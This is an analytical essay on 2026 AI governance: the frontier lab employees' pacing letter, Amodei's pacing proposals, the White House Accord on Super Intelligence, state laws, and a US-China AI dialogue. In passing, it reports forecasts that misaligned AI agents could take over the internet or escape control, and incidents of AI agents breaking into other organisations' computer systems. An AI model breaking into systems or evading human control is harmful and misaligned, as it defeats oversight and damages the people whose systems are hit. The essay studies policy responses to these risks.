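On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote about it.

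All the original signatories worked at companies building the most advanced models, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) noted, and Amodei was one of them. This fits the authorship claim closely, although these people also knew the most about what their employers were doing. They wanted a government to control any slowdown, so their proposal is hard to describe as a bid for company control. OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi, quotes the company's statement that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other laboratories and the open-source community. Companies would therefore help design the tools for a slowdown under government leadership.

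Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also said development might need to be paced to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and Anthropic had given this problem as its reason for weakening its promise in February. A government could solve it by slowing all companies at once.

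Six weeks later Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He invoked two forecasts. One was that AI systems, which had begun to help build their own successors, could improve faster than people could understand or control them. The other was that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

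1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Companies stand to gain authority from the second. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. If a government accepted his forecast and granted that support, the companies could coordinate in ways the law now discourages.

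A general slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. Suppose one company leads another by three months. If both work at half speed, the second needs six months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead in time doubles. A limit on only the most capable models could instead shrink the lead, because the second company could keep catching up. Amodei said coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. Whether it would be fair to everyone else depends on details he had not yet settled.

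He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. That is true, and it answers O'Sullivan's complaint about hurry better than most company statements do. But none of the three steps gave the public a part in setting the pace, and a forecast of rapid progress became a reason for companies to act before legislatures did. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that by September he was urging companies to set standards together while legislatures caught up.

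### Divided executives, unconvinced governments

Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also supported the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies would then have more powerful systems than anyone outside them could use or examine, which is close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

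Other company heads disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rejected calls for a pause, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each lab should set its own pace, according to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* on the Vietnamese news site 24h. Both positions fit their firms' interests, since a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and an agreed limit could leave Meta permanently behind if, as Alberto argues, Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier AI.

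Amodei also had an interest, because Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards selling its shares to the public. Some commentators dismissed the essay as marketing, and a warning that AI is dangerously powerful can advertise it. But a cap on progress would also limit what Anthropic could sell, and Amodei called for evaluators who could catch his own company breaking its promises, which he would be unlikely to do if the warning were only marketing.

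President Trump called the worries a hoax on 14 September. Alberto reports that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins," and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. The essay gave Chinese critics some basis for this, since The Indian Express notes that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States. Vice President Vance warned that calls for regulation might be a Trojan horse for companies that would profit from new rules, 24h reports. His warning is a version of the authority claim, made by a member of a government that preferred lighter rules.

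The companies wanted different things, and the president rejected the warnings, so these reactions don't fit a simple story of capture, in which companies frighten officials into giving them what they want. But rejecting a warning can also leave companies in charge, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to take decisions away from them.

### Five days to an accord

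On 24 September, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the two talked about AI, and Zuckerberg discussed a set of principles with Huang before sending a draft to other executives, whose support Huang helped win. Stan draws on an account first published by Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and on a Politico report in which two people said administration officials had helped shape the text.

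On 29 September Trump signed the result, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The document is about 300 words long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of it, including four layers of checks that each company is to put in place:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems;
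- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The accord sets no penalties. As Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a government auditor or a common testing method, so each company could choose its own auditor and method. Trump called the accord morally binding. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

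Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names executives from Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Palantir who attended the meeting without signing, but nobody from a union, a consumer group or a university. Six companies agreed on terms for restraining themselves, one of their executives wrote the first draft, and the president signed the accord. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the authority claim.

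Critics also claim that narratives about the future give companies this power, but the record supports this less well. The accord's chief author wasn't one of the executives who had warned about losing control. Zuckerberg opposed coordinated pacing, and the accord sets no limit on pace. 24h reports that in an August call with Trump he argued against an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or ban them. The accord provides for outside audits but no such regulator. He seems to have got his way mainly through access to powerful people, which large companies had long before anyone forecast AGI.

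The warnings may still have mattered, because without them the administration might not have wanted any accord. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. People who wanted a slower pace therefore got one of the least demanding parts of their plan, in a form that the companies could supervise. That summer, AI agents built by leading companies had also broken into other organisations' computer systems, which gave officials and executives a reason to act that didn't depend on any forecast.

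On the same day, Trump ordered government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes the stated aim of capturing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." Business Standard reports that officials had 60 days to propose a definition. The government was calling the systems it already used by the name of a future technology before it had decided what the name meant. This is an example of a sociotechnical imaginary, and it came from a president who dismissed the dangers most people associate with the word.

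### What has happened since

Stan wrote in October that the accord had no timeline. It acquired one on 3 December, when officials met the six companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
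| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

Deadlines make broken promises easier to notice. But the announcement mentions no penalty for missing one, and the companies would have a month after hiring their auditors to finish the standards those auditors were to check. The participants were again officials and the six companies.

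Amodei had meanwhile asked for more than the accord contained. In his November essay he outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The same belief about rivals was behind Anthropic's change of policy in February, and it also limited what he asked of the government.

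A company that seeks binding rules for itself is not simply trying to keep control, but it can try to base those rules on practices it already follows. Amodei said Anthropic had begun to follow his principles voluntarily. If its rivals had to change more than Anthropic did, complying with the law would cost them more.

Some people who fear superintelligence found this inadequate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race towards better safety practices, and that its example encourages others to run both races. He also says Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful engineering can make the risks very small. But he credits Amodei with treating his five principles as a minimum and opposing a broad federal ban on state AI laws. That opposition is some evidence against the suspicion that Amodei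 wanted mild federal rules only to block stricter ones.

### Laws the companies could not decline

States, as well as the White House, set rules for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. It concerns catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027.

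These laws are the clearest evidence against a simple version of the authority claim. Legislators took warnings of catastrophe seriously and responded by putting duties on the companies instead of handing decisions over to them. But the duties are modest. Under SB 53 each company still writes its own framework, an arrangement much like the one *Whose Safety?* criticizes. If a company weakened its framework as Anthropic weakened its policy, the law would make it publish its reasons but wouldn't necessarily stop it. A fine of $1 million is also tiny for a company that earns billions.

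Other laws bind companies without relying on any forecast of AGI. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some custom AI characters before then. The law took that decision away from the companies. The EU's changes that month partly favoured companies. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but also banned AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026. British ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill.

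American officials also began to use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several leading AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to get rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring say the group is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, and report within 120 days. These groups represent a much wider range of interests than the guests at the September lunch, but officials don't have to follow their advice.

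Companies were on both sides of the argument over pacing, so almost any outcome would have pleased some of them. That a government did what a company wanted is therefore weak evidence that the company influenced it. Reports of who wrote a draft are much better evidence about influence, as is a law that passed despite objections from the firms it regulates.

### Other countries' place in the argument

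On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms said the technology could be a risk to everyone. The Council's members that year included Somalia, Liberia, Pakistan and Colombia, so for once representatives of poorer countries heard the warning directly from the people building the systems. The Council can pass resolutions that bind states, but a briefing creates no obligations. It did confirm the company heads as people governments consult about humanity's future, which was part of what Guterres had objected to in Delhi. But it would hardly have been better if they had warned investors and American officials and not the rest of the world.

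Two days later the United States and China announced a dialogue about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*.

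On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen later that month to advance the dialogue.

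The president had dismissed warnings about AI and said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead, but he still agreed to measures against accidents. He could have done so without accepting any forecast of superintelligence. Rival powers set up hotlines because they fear misunderstandings, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. Two governments gained a role here, while companies and other states did not. If an AI system built in California or Hangzhou escaped control, people in Kenya or Brazil would have to rely on those two governments to have warned each other in time.

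### What these cases can show about cause

A case history can show who drafted a document and what changed afterwards, but it is much harder to show that a forecast caused the change. The three cases here aren't independent, since Anthropic appears in all of them and the third partly grew out of the same worry about rivals as the second. They are also unusual. When an official ignores a forecast of AGI, there is little to study, so famous decisions will make forecasts look more influential than they are.

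In March 2023 the pause letter warned about powerful AI, and the leading companies carried on. In 2026 several of their heads accepted the need to slow down. The fear of losing control was not new, so something else probably explains the change. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and he cited the acceleration and the incidents of summer 2026 as his reasons for changing his mind. That account is plausible, but executives' explanations of their own decisions are not neutral evidence.

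The documents would be more useful. Comparing Zuckerberg's first draft of the accord with the final text would show what the officials added or removed. Anthropic's internal discussions could show whether anyone expected a pause under the old policy. The Federal Trade Commission is likely to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over records, so its investigation may eventually reveal what some of them planned before they heard the forecasts or found them convenient.
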